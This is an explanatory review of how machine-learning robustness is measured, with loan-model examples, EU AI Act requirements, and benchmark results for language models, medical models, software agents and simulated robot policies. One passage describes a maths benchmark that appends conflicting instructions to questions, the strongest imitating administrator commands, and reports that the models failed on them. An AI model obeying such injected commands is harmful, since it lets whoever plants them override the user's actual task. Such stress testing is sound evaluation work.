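A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, which makes it hard to tell whether it handles the shift itself any better. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on shifted data, and another falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model scores higher on the shifted data, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

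To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues first establish what is normal. They took 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and compared each model's standard accuracy with its accuracy on shifted data. A line fitted to these results, on a scale that stretches out the accuracies near 0 and 1, gives the expected shifted accuracy β(a) for any standard accuracy a. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it is above or below that expectation:

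ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary models that score 0.80 on the standard test score 0.66 on the shifted data, and those that score 0.90 score 0.78. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.09, and the second has 0.76 − 0.78 = −0.02.

A bank choosing between these two models should still take the second, because it is more accurate on both tests. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method helps with a shift. Because a method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on the shifted data, Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one set of videos, models trained to resist attacks had an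 average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5.

The baseline β also requires many comparable models. A bank with only one loan model doesn't have these, and training dozens would be expensive.

### Weighting by frequency in use

The earlier weighted sum over groups of applicants also works for the results of perturbation tests. If the conditions tested don't overlap, the overall rise in failures in use is

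rise = Σₖ wₖ Δpₖ

where wₖ is the share of traffic in condition k and Δpₖ is the rise in the failure rate there. If blank credit scores affect 1% of applications and raise the failure rate by 20 points, they add 0.2 points overall. If misspelled employers affect half of all applications and raise it by 2 points, they add 1 point. A report that averaged the two results equally would give a rise of 11 points, when the true total is 1.2.

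The bank may still want to fix the blank credit scores first. If each of those failures costs five times as much as one caused by a misspelling, the two problems are equally expensive. The 1% may also be mostly people new to the country, who would have good reason to object if an average hid how often the model fails for them.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, apply the same weighting to a single prediction. They calculate the probability that a realistic error in the input would change it:

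P = ∫ L(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Here x is the input and x′ is a possible error in it. L is 1 if adding the error changes the prediction and 0 otherwise, and p(x′) is the probability density of that error. The robustness of the prediction is 1 − P. In practice, a tester estimates P by sampling:

1. Write a program that generates errors as often as they occur in reality. For numbers, this could be a bell curve whose width comes from the known accuracy of a sensor. For categories, it could be a table of how often each one gets recorded as another.
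2. Draw many errors, such as 10,000, and add each to the original input.
3. Run the model on the results and count how often its prediction changes.

A common alternative is to find the smallest change that flips a prediction, and to treat the prediction as more robust the larger that change is. Scher and Trügler show that this can mislead. Suppose one applicant would be refused if her recorded income were $2,000 lower, and another if his recorded debts were $2,000 higher. Both are $2,000 from a refusal. But if errors in income have a standard deviation of $2,000 and errors in debt have one of $500, the first applicant has a 16% chance of a wrong refusal and the second has about three chances in 100,000. The shape of the decision boundary matters too, because an input may be fairly far from the boundary but close enough for changes in many directions to flip the prediction.

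The method measures whether small changes in the input would change a decision, but even a very stable decision can be wrong. Scher and Trügler describe one use where measuring stability is enough. When a customer challenges an insurer's refusal, the insurer can show that slightly different data would have led to the same result. It can also have a person review decisions that small changes would alter.

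Estimating P doesn't require covering the region around an input with samples. With 10,000 samples and a P of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 of a percentage point, however many features there are. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they consider the method suitable only for inputs with few features, on the grounds that covering the region takes too many samples when there are many. Step 1 is the bigger obstacle. An engineer can describe the errors of a thermometer, but nobody has a good formula for how often each possible change to a street photo occurs.

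### The smallest shift that causes a set loss

When a tester doesn't know how likely each change is, another approach is to ask how far the data would have to move before the model became unacceptable. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, define stability this way:

R(r) = the minimum cost of a shift that raises the model's average loss to r

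The loss can be the error rate. A shift can alter the values in the records, give some records more weight than others, or do both, and the tester sets a penalty for each kind of change. If the penalty for altering values is infinite, the method only reweights the records, which imitates a change in the mix of customers. If the penalty for reweighting is infinite, it only alters values, which imitates corrupted data. A higher R means a more stable model. The tester can also compare how sensitive the model is to each feature by allowing changes to only one feature at a time.

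The loan model that was right about 92% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones illustrates the reweighting. If the bank's limit is 85%, the share of self-employed applicants would have to rise from 1% to about 17% for accuracy to fall that far. Giving more weight to all the records that the model gets wrong, whichever group they belong to, reaches 85% with a smaller shift. Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the penalties that Blanchet and colleagues use for reweighting, is 0.33 for the first shift and 0.02 for the second.

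The method would report 0.02, even though the bank's customers may never change in a way that resembles that shift. Scher and Trügler's objection to the nearest flip also applies here, because the nearest harmful shift may be unlikely. R is therefore better for comparing two models on the same data than for predicting whether either will fail.

### Who sets the pass mark?

None of these measures comes with a natural limit. The table applies five plausible rules to the 1,000 loans with clerical errors.

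| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the edit is at least 85% | 88% | Pass |
| Accuracy drops by no more than 3 points | 2 points | Pass |
| The tester is 95% confident that the drop is below 3 points | Upper limit of 3.5 points | Fail |
| The drop is not statistically significant | p ≈ 0.025 | Fail |
| The flip rate is no more than 5% | 8% | Fail |

The fourth rule is bad because it rewards small tests. If the model's predictions became wrong for five of 100 loans and right for three, accuracy would still drop by 2 points, but the drop would be far from statistically significant. The third rule encourages larger tests, because a company can pass only if it collects enough data to rule out a large drop.

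A company that chooses both the perturbations and the limit can nearly always find a combination that its model passes. It helps to fix both before the test and to base the perturbations on counts from real traffic. The company must also decide which errors matter, because a flip rate that is acceptable in one direction could be unacceptable in the other. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that keeps out harmful ones, with a system for spotting shoplifters, whose owner may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

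### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare robustness results.

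Tamponi and colleagues criticize the article for setting no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. An auditor using *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, can therefore answer yes or no on whether a company has completed and recorded robustness tests, but must judge whether the tests covered all relevant scenarios and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

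Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because no single flip rate could suit both exam scoring and surgery. Companies aren't entirely free to choose easy tests, since Article 9 requires them to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. Lawmakers left the details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough, and propose separate standards for each field that list the perturbations that matter there.

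The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on October 21, 2026. Only one harmonised standard had come out by then, and it covers quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, gives August 4, 2026 as the start date for work on a part about robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the companion part on accuracy as not specific to any sector, the approach Tamponi and colleagues warned against. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

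Partly because of the missing standards, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private bank that put its loan model into service in November 2027 and left the design unchanged would not have to meet Article 15.

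## What do these tests find in recent language models and robots?

Golsefid ran the 4,473 edited mathematics questions on four models: o4-mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Six of the seven families of edits leave the right answer unchanged. They reword the problem, add typos, change the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the text with background, or append an instruction that conflicts with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable. The table gives each model's accuracy on the 100 original problems and its stability on each family of edits. Stability is the average that gives more weight to larger edits.

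| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Changed layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
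| Unanswerable questions | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more than three points of accuracy on any of the first five kinds of edit. Of the two weaker models, GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points when the problem contained extra text, and Phi-4-mini lost 25 points when it contained typos. Extra text did not lower Phi-4-mini's accuracy.

Conflicting instructions hurt all four models' performance. The mildest instructions are suggestions containing words like "perhaps", and the strongest imitate commands from an administrator. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached their collapse points only at the strongest level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth and GPT-4o mini at the second. These may not all be failures, because the instruction arrives in the same message as the problem and a model could reasonably conclude that the user has changed their mind. The fake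 administrator commands are closer to an attack than to anything a pupil would type by accident.

How often the models recognized an unanswerable question depended on what made it unanswerable. They recognized 92% to 95% of questions with missing information, 78% to 90% of those with fabricated evidence, 36% to 74% of those about values nobody can know yet, and 33% to 67% of those about invented entities. Three models recognized 7% or 8% of questions with impossible premises, while Phi-4-mini, the weakest at mathematics, recognized 47%. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to most questions with missing information.

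All four models are well behind today's best models, and GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024. Their scores are a poor guide to how the best models perform now, although the stronger two of the four already handled most surface changes well.

### Medical questions

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with at least one image, such as a scan or a photo of a rash. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A high score on the JAMA questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

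The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20% on average and rarely above 26%. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well as GPT-5, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is arguably the best response, but the prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the others were following instructions when they guessed.

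In a further test, the researchers replaced the wrong options, one by one, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% when all four had been replaced. A model that had simply memorized which answer goes with which question should still have picked the right one, so the original wrong options must have given GPT-5 some information to guess from. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and a familiar set of five options may also identify a question that the model saw in training. With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

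The evidence that models depend on the order of the options is weaker. When GPT-5 answered without the image, shuffling the options lowered its accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, a net loss of 10 questions out of 175. By McNemar's test, that loss is statistically significant only if no more than 26 answers changed between right and wrong, in either direction. With the image, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after shuffling. Gu and colleagues suggest that chance may explain this rise, but they treat the slightly larger fall as a sign of shortcuts.

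Their last change to the questions resembles a contrast set. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that repeated its old answers would have scored close to zero on the questions it had previously got right, so both models must have used the new image much of the time. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge.

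In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested how medical language models handle the way patients talk. Clinicians wrote six sets of 40 paired cases, each pair with a clean version and a messier one. The messier versions add irrelevant detail, use everyday words, have the patient contradict the clinical findings, add emotional language, scramble the order of events, or change the patient's age, sex and background. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and its grades on a sample agreed well with those of two clinicians.

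Everyday wording made little difference to the four large models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Each identified the most urgent problem in 39 of the 40 clean cases and 38 of the 40 reworded ones. Contradictions had more effect, as the table shows. The table also includes three smaller Qwen3 models: one stored at low (4-bit) precision to save memory, an ordinary one with 8 billion parameters, and a version of that 8-billion-parameter model with extra medical training.

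| Model | Right on clean cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right with contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

On the contradictory cases, nine of GPT-5's 33 correct answers became wrong and five of its wrong answers became right, a net loss of four that is well within chance. Shen and colleagues emphasize the nine, and suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too ready to believe patients. GPT-5 answered 29 of the contradictory cases correctly and DeepSeek answered 38, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

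The edits also changed more than they were meant to. In the published example of a contradiction, a patient claims that his diabetes is well controlled despite blurred vision and itching. The clean version already contains this conflict and explains what the symptoms probably mean. The messier version adds chatter but also removes that helpful explanation. The published example of a demographic change is worse because it also changes the symptoms. A 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest for ten minutes becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who mentions itchy feet first and says her chest felt "a bit tight". A model that extracts different facts from these two cases isn't necessarily biased. The researchers counted between 4 and 13 biased pairs out of 40 for each model, but some of those differences may come from edits like this one.

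They also consider the 4-bit model's low number of flips falsely reassuring, because it listed the relevant facts poorly in noisy cases, and they describe its judgments as "absent, not stable". Yet it was right in 37 of the 40 contradictory cases, more than GPT-5, so it was clearly making judgments. A simpler reading is that spotting a contradiction and listing facts are separate skills, and stability at one doesn't show competence at the other.

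The score for listing facts has a problem of its own. Its published formula is

score = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Tokens are the small pieces of text that make up a reply. Recall is the share of relevant facts that the model reported, and purity is the share of its reported facts that were relevant. Neither share can exceed 1, so even a perfect one-token reply would score only 3.3, yet GPT-5's reported average on the noisy cases is 4.98. If the formula merely omits a constant multiplier, the scores can still be compared, and emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%.

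### Do models become stable on tasks they master?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully that models become robust on a task once they master it, without further effort, so researchers could spend less time measuring robustness separately. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging movie reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered each question 24 times, once for every combination of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of randomness in the model's output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

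Arithmetic forces part of this relationship. With *k* versions of each question and an average accuracy of *a*, a model's worst-case accuracy is at least

1 − k(1 − a)

With two versions of each question and 97% accuracy, the minimum consistency is 94%, so a model that chooses between two answers can change its answer on at most 6% of the questions. With 24 versions, the minimum is only 28%, though consistency would be about 48% if errors were independent. On the movie reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions, a level that high accuracy alone didn't guarantee.

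But Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models' consistency with what independent errors would produce, and this baseline is easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions right and has a 70% chance of getting each version of the other 10% right. Its accuracy is 97%, and it is consistent on about 90% of the questions. It easily beats the baseline, yet its answers to a tenth of the questions are unreliable. Results like those on the movie reviews may mean only that errors concentrate on a few hard questions.

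The correlation also comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, so it is of limited help in choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. An inaccurate model can also be consistent. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) but the highest robustness score (0.63).

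Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light edits that preserve a question's meaning. Within that limit, the claim fits o4-mini's results on reworded mathematics and the large models' results on everyday medical wording. It doesn't explain why irrelevant sentences hurt GPT-4o mini but not Phi-4-mini, which was less accurate on the original questions. However, 89% accuracy may be too low to count as mastery.

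Most of the other failures involve changes to the meaning or the task. o4-mini solved 98% of the original mathematics problems but did no better than GPT-4o mini on problems with impossible premises. Qwen3-Max answered all 40 clean medical cases correctly but got six wrong when they contained contradictions. A hospital could not detect such failures from accuracy on clean cases, so it would need to test for them separately.

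### Software agents

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also exclude models that use tools. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling other software, such as a calendar or a flight search. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its metamorphic relation is that two wordings of the same request must lead to the same final state. For a flight booking, a program checks that the right passenger has a confirmed reservation, so no language model has to judge the result.

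Rewording the requests, adding irrelevant details and inserting corrections partway through lowered the success rate of agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. Agents based on GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each percentage comes from 160 attempts at only 20 tasks, with eight attempts per task. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the drop was 14 more failures, and failing a single task in all eight attempts would account for more than half of them.

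Gupta also made the agents' tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data. ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and action, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents such as ReAct cope better under stress, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares models released over 24 months. Most did nearly as well when their tools were faulty or their environment was changed, though the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. Overall reliability, which also includes giving the same result on repeated runs, improved only slightly over the period. It should have risen much faster if it simply followed from general ability.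 Larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent from run to run.

Other benchmarks each focus on one part of the agent's surroundings. *When Tools Fail* (2026) covers how agents change their plans after a tool fails. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) varies the personality of a simulated user while keeping the task the same.

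### Robots in simulation

Performance drops far more in robots than in language models when conditions change. The main evidence comes from two extensions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must, for example, put a can of soup in a basket. A model called a policy controls the arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Many policies succeed at more than 90% of the standard tasks, which closely resemble their training examples.

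*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies and 42 kinds of change, 22 that take effect before the robot starts and 20 while it is working. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven policies under 22 kinds of change at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated attempts, including some with no change. The table gives success rates for some of the policies. A dash means the benchmark did not include the policy.

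| Policy | Pro2.0: unchanged | Pro2.0: changed before | Pro2.0: changed during | MOR: unchanged | MOR: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 92.1% | 52.9% | 61.0% | 79.0% | 39.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% | – | – |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% | – | – |
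| CogACT | – | – | – | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| AVA-VLA | – | – | – | 95.0% | 49.7% |

In some of the failures in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies seem to repeat movements they learned in training. They reached for the usual place after the researchers moved the object, and still made grasping motions after the researchers removed it. They also made nearly the same movements when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. Their good results on reworded instructions are therefore less impressive, since a policy that ignored the text would get the same results.

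At least two policies do respond to the text, though not usefully. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one distracting clause to the original instruction reduced the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2% of their usual levels. The other five policies kept 60% to 73% of their usual success rates.

Both papers stress that policies rank differently on changed tasks. FastWAM did better than π0.5 on unchanged tasks and worse on changed ones, whether the change came before or during the task. In LIBERO-MOR, CogACT trailed AVA-VLA by one percentage point on unchanged tasks, which is two attempts out of 200 and effectively a tie, and led by nearly nine points on changed ones. The best two and the worst two of the seven policies kept their places. Success on unchanged tasks therefore predicted the ranking in LIBERO-MOR fairly well, but it predicted success rates on changed tasks very poorly.

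The timing of a change also matters. When the researchers moved the container that an object had to go into, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if they moved it before the task started and 29.2% if they moved it during the task. The pattern was reversed for the camera, with 6.3% success when it was moved before the start and 60.8% when it was moved during the task. This is probably because moving the container partway through makes the robot's current plan wrong, while a camera moved partway through has already supplied good images for the first part of the task. Testing only changed starting scenes would have overstated how well LingBot-VA handles a moved container and understated how well it handles a moved camera.

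The researchers also tested five policies with a pause after the disturbance, which raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of them. But after the pause, π0.5 succeeded 93.1% of the time under each of ten different disturbances, almost the same as its 93.3% on undisturbed tasks. Ten unrelated disturbances are unlikely to produce identical success rates, so the pause may have cancelled the disturbance instead of helping the policy recover.

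Combined changes caused the lowest scores. π0.5 succeeded at least 70% of the time under each of two changes separately, but only 12.5% of the time under both together. Multiplying the separate rates predicts about 65%. Four very different policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% under the same pair. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so scores near one in eight could mean that the combination made seven of them impossible. The paper describes six rounds of human review for the single changes but none for the combinations. A more convincing case combines a moved container with a disturbance from which the robot has to recover. π0.5 scored 22.9%, compared with about 50% predicted from the separate rates, and the other four policies scored below 2%.

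The two benchmarks give different results for simple rewording. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.5 points when instructions were reworded, and π0.5 lost none. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT lost about a third of its successes under language changes other than the distracting clause, and π0.5 lost about a third across all the language changes. Those changes include typos and missing details, which may be harder to handle than rewording. But several policies in LIBERO-MOR lost a large share of their successes at the mildest setting and little more at stronger ones. TBD-VLA, for example, kept about 68% of its successes at every strength of motion blur. A loss that doesn't grow with severity could come from something in the altered runs other than the intended change. Chen and colleagues could check this by running the tasks through the same software with the strength of each change set to zero.

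Extra training can remove some of these weaknesses. LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 further on ten examples from each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks with five kinds of change. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera. The extra training targeted the same five kinds of change as the test, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds.

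## Do artificial changes predict failures on naturally different data?

A bank that plans to open a branch in an area with many self-employed people can relabel some of its salaried applicants as self-employed and choose the loan model that performs best on the edited applications. It can check that choice only after borrowers at the new branch have repaid or defaulted.

The edited applications are an *artificial shift*, meaning one made by changing existing data. The new branch's applications are a *natural shift*, which comes from differences in how, where or when unedited data was collected. *Predictive validity* is how closely test results match the failures that later appear on real data or in live use. A test might predict which of several models will do best, how much accuracy a model will lose, or which inputs it will get wrong, but predicting one of these well doesn't guarantee predicting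 the others. Most direct comparisons of the two kinds of shift date from 2017 to 2021 and used models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence about the tests than about current models.

### 204 image classifiers

In the largest comparison, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. They also included adversarial changes, which are slight pixel changes chosen to reduce the model's accuracy as much as possible. The natural shifts used only unedited photos and video frames. For example, ImageNetV2 is a new test set built by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet, and ObjectNet has photos of objects from many viewpoints and against many backgrounds.

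The team compared models by effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy, and calculated correlations only on models with special robustness training or extra training data. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. On ObjectNet, the correlations were −0.01 for image corruptions and −0.26 for adversarial changes.

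Ordinary accuracy explained almost all the differences between models' scores on ImageNetV2, leaving very little else to predict. The remaining differences were mostly less than one percentage point in either direction. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photos, so chance in which photos were included can shift a model's score by almost half a point. Testing every model on the same photos cancels some of this noise, but the rest would weaken any correlation. Ordinary accuracy left more variation unexplained on ObjectNet, and robustness to corruptions predicted none of it.

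Some single corruptions predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the average of all of them. Robustness to a change in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with it, and robustness to a change in color saturation had 0.55. But these were the best of 43 artificial tests, and the best of so many will usually predict less well on the next dataset. The team ran most corruptions both with and without saving the edited image as a compressed file before passing it to the model. Without that step, the two correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.35.

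Artificial tests predicted robustness better on video. For single frames from two video collections, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.61 and 0.52 with effective robustness. Robustness to adversarial changes correlated at 0.84 and 0.70 with staying correct across neighboring frames. This is plausible because neighboring frames differ only slightly, like an image before and after an adversarial change. It also fits the earlier finding that models trained to resist attacks had positive effective robustness on video. Robustness to simulated fog correlated negatively with staying correct across neighboring frames, at about −0.6, so choosing models by how well they handled fog would have tended to favor the less steady ones.

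### Choosing a better mix of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that some selections of corruptions predict failures on naturally different data much better than others. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection, has 15 corruptions, several of which are kinds of noise or blur. A model's score on ImageNet-C therefore counts robustness to noise several times.

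The team started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on either one makes it more robust to the other. The team then used a clustering program to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, the team measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. Losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

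Next, the team drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each of several designs and correlated the models' losses on them with their losses on five natural datasets. Selections of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 if they covered two categories and 0.716 if they covered all six. Selections of 18, with three from each category, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The average also fell, from 0.740 to 0.680, as the team made selections of 12 corruptions less balanced.

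These figures are imprecise because they come from only 21 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The advantage over ImageNet-C is small compared with the width of that interval, and another set of models might not reproduce it. The result for the number of categories is more convincing because covering more categories helped on all five natural datasets.

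### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 with image corruptions, and Laugros and colleagues found 0.86.

| | Taori and colleagues | Laugros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those of the 204 with robustness training or extra data | 15 with special training and 6 plain counterparts |
| Measure | Effective robustness | Drop in accuracy |
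| Adjustment for ordinary accuracy | Yes | No |
| Corruptions and ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | 0.86 (ImageNet-C) |
| Corruptions and ObjectNet | −0.01 | 0.81 (ImageNet-C) |

The main difference is probably the adjustment for ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model's score on corrupted images is S = a + u and its score on natural data is N = a + v. Here a is its ordinary accuracy, and u and v are whatever is specific to each shift. If a, u and v are unrelated to one another, the correlation between the two scores is

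corr(S, N) = σₐ² / √((σₐ² + σᵤ²)(σₐ² + σᵥ²))

where each σ is a standard deviation across models. If ordinary accuracy varies by 8 points, u by 3 and v by 2, the correlation is 0.91. Yet knowing how a model handles corruptions, beyond its ordinary accuracy, would reveal nothing about how it handles the natural shift.

Laugros and colleagues used drops in accuracy instead of raw scores, but this doesn't solve the problem because accurate and inaccurate models usually lose different numbers of points. In Taori and colleagues' results, the small network ResNet-18 fell 34.8 points on corrupted images, from 69.8% to 35.0%, while the larger ResNet-152 fell 30.5 points, from 78.3% to 47.8%. If accurate models also lose less on natural data, the two drops will be correlated for that reason alone.

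Laugros and colleagues recognize that drops in accuracy are comparable only between models of similar ordinary accuracy, and they report that their 21 models met this condition. That is hard to accept, because Taori and colleagues measured quite different accuracies for three of the kinds of model they included: about 70% for a plain ResNet-18, about 62% for a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks and about 84% for a much larger network trained on extra data.

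Ordinary accuracy might also explain a result that Laugros and colleagues left unexplained. Their balanced selections did better than ImageNet-C on average but worse on ImageNetV2, where they reached 0.785. Ordinary accuracy predicts results on ImageNetV2 better than on the other natural shifts. If ImageNet-C scores largely reflect ordinary accuracy, ImageNet-C should do especially well on ImageNetV2. Recalculating the correlations with effective robustness could test this.

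Taori and colleagues explain an earlier disagreement about video the same way. Keren Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under color changes, without fully adjusting for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found corresponding correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 in their experiment.

The two results are therefore compatible. If a bank has several models of very different quality, the one that does best on edited applications will probably also do best at the new branch, but the held-out score would probably have picked the same model without extra testing. The bank needs a perturbation test most when two models have nearly equal held-out scores, and the low correlations suggest that a broad average over many perturbations may not help much then. Balanced selections might do better, but we can't tell from Laugros and colleagues' results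 without the adjustment.

### Bad weather on real streets

A more recent paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, which has street photos taken in ordinary weather. The paper compared their scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC, which has photos of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, but it varied greatly by condition.

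| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
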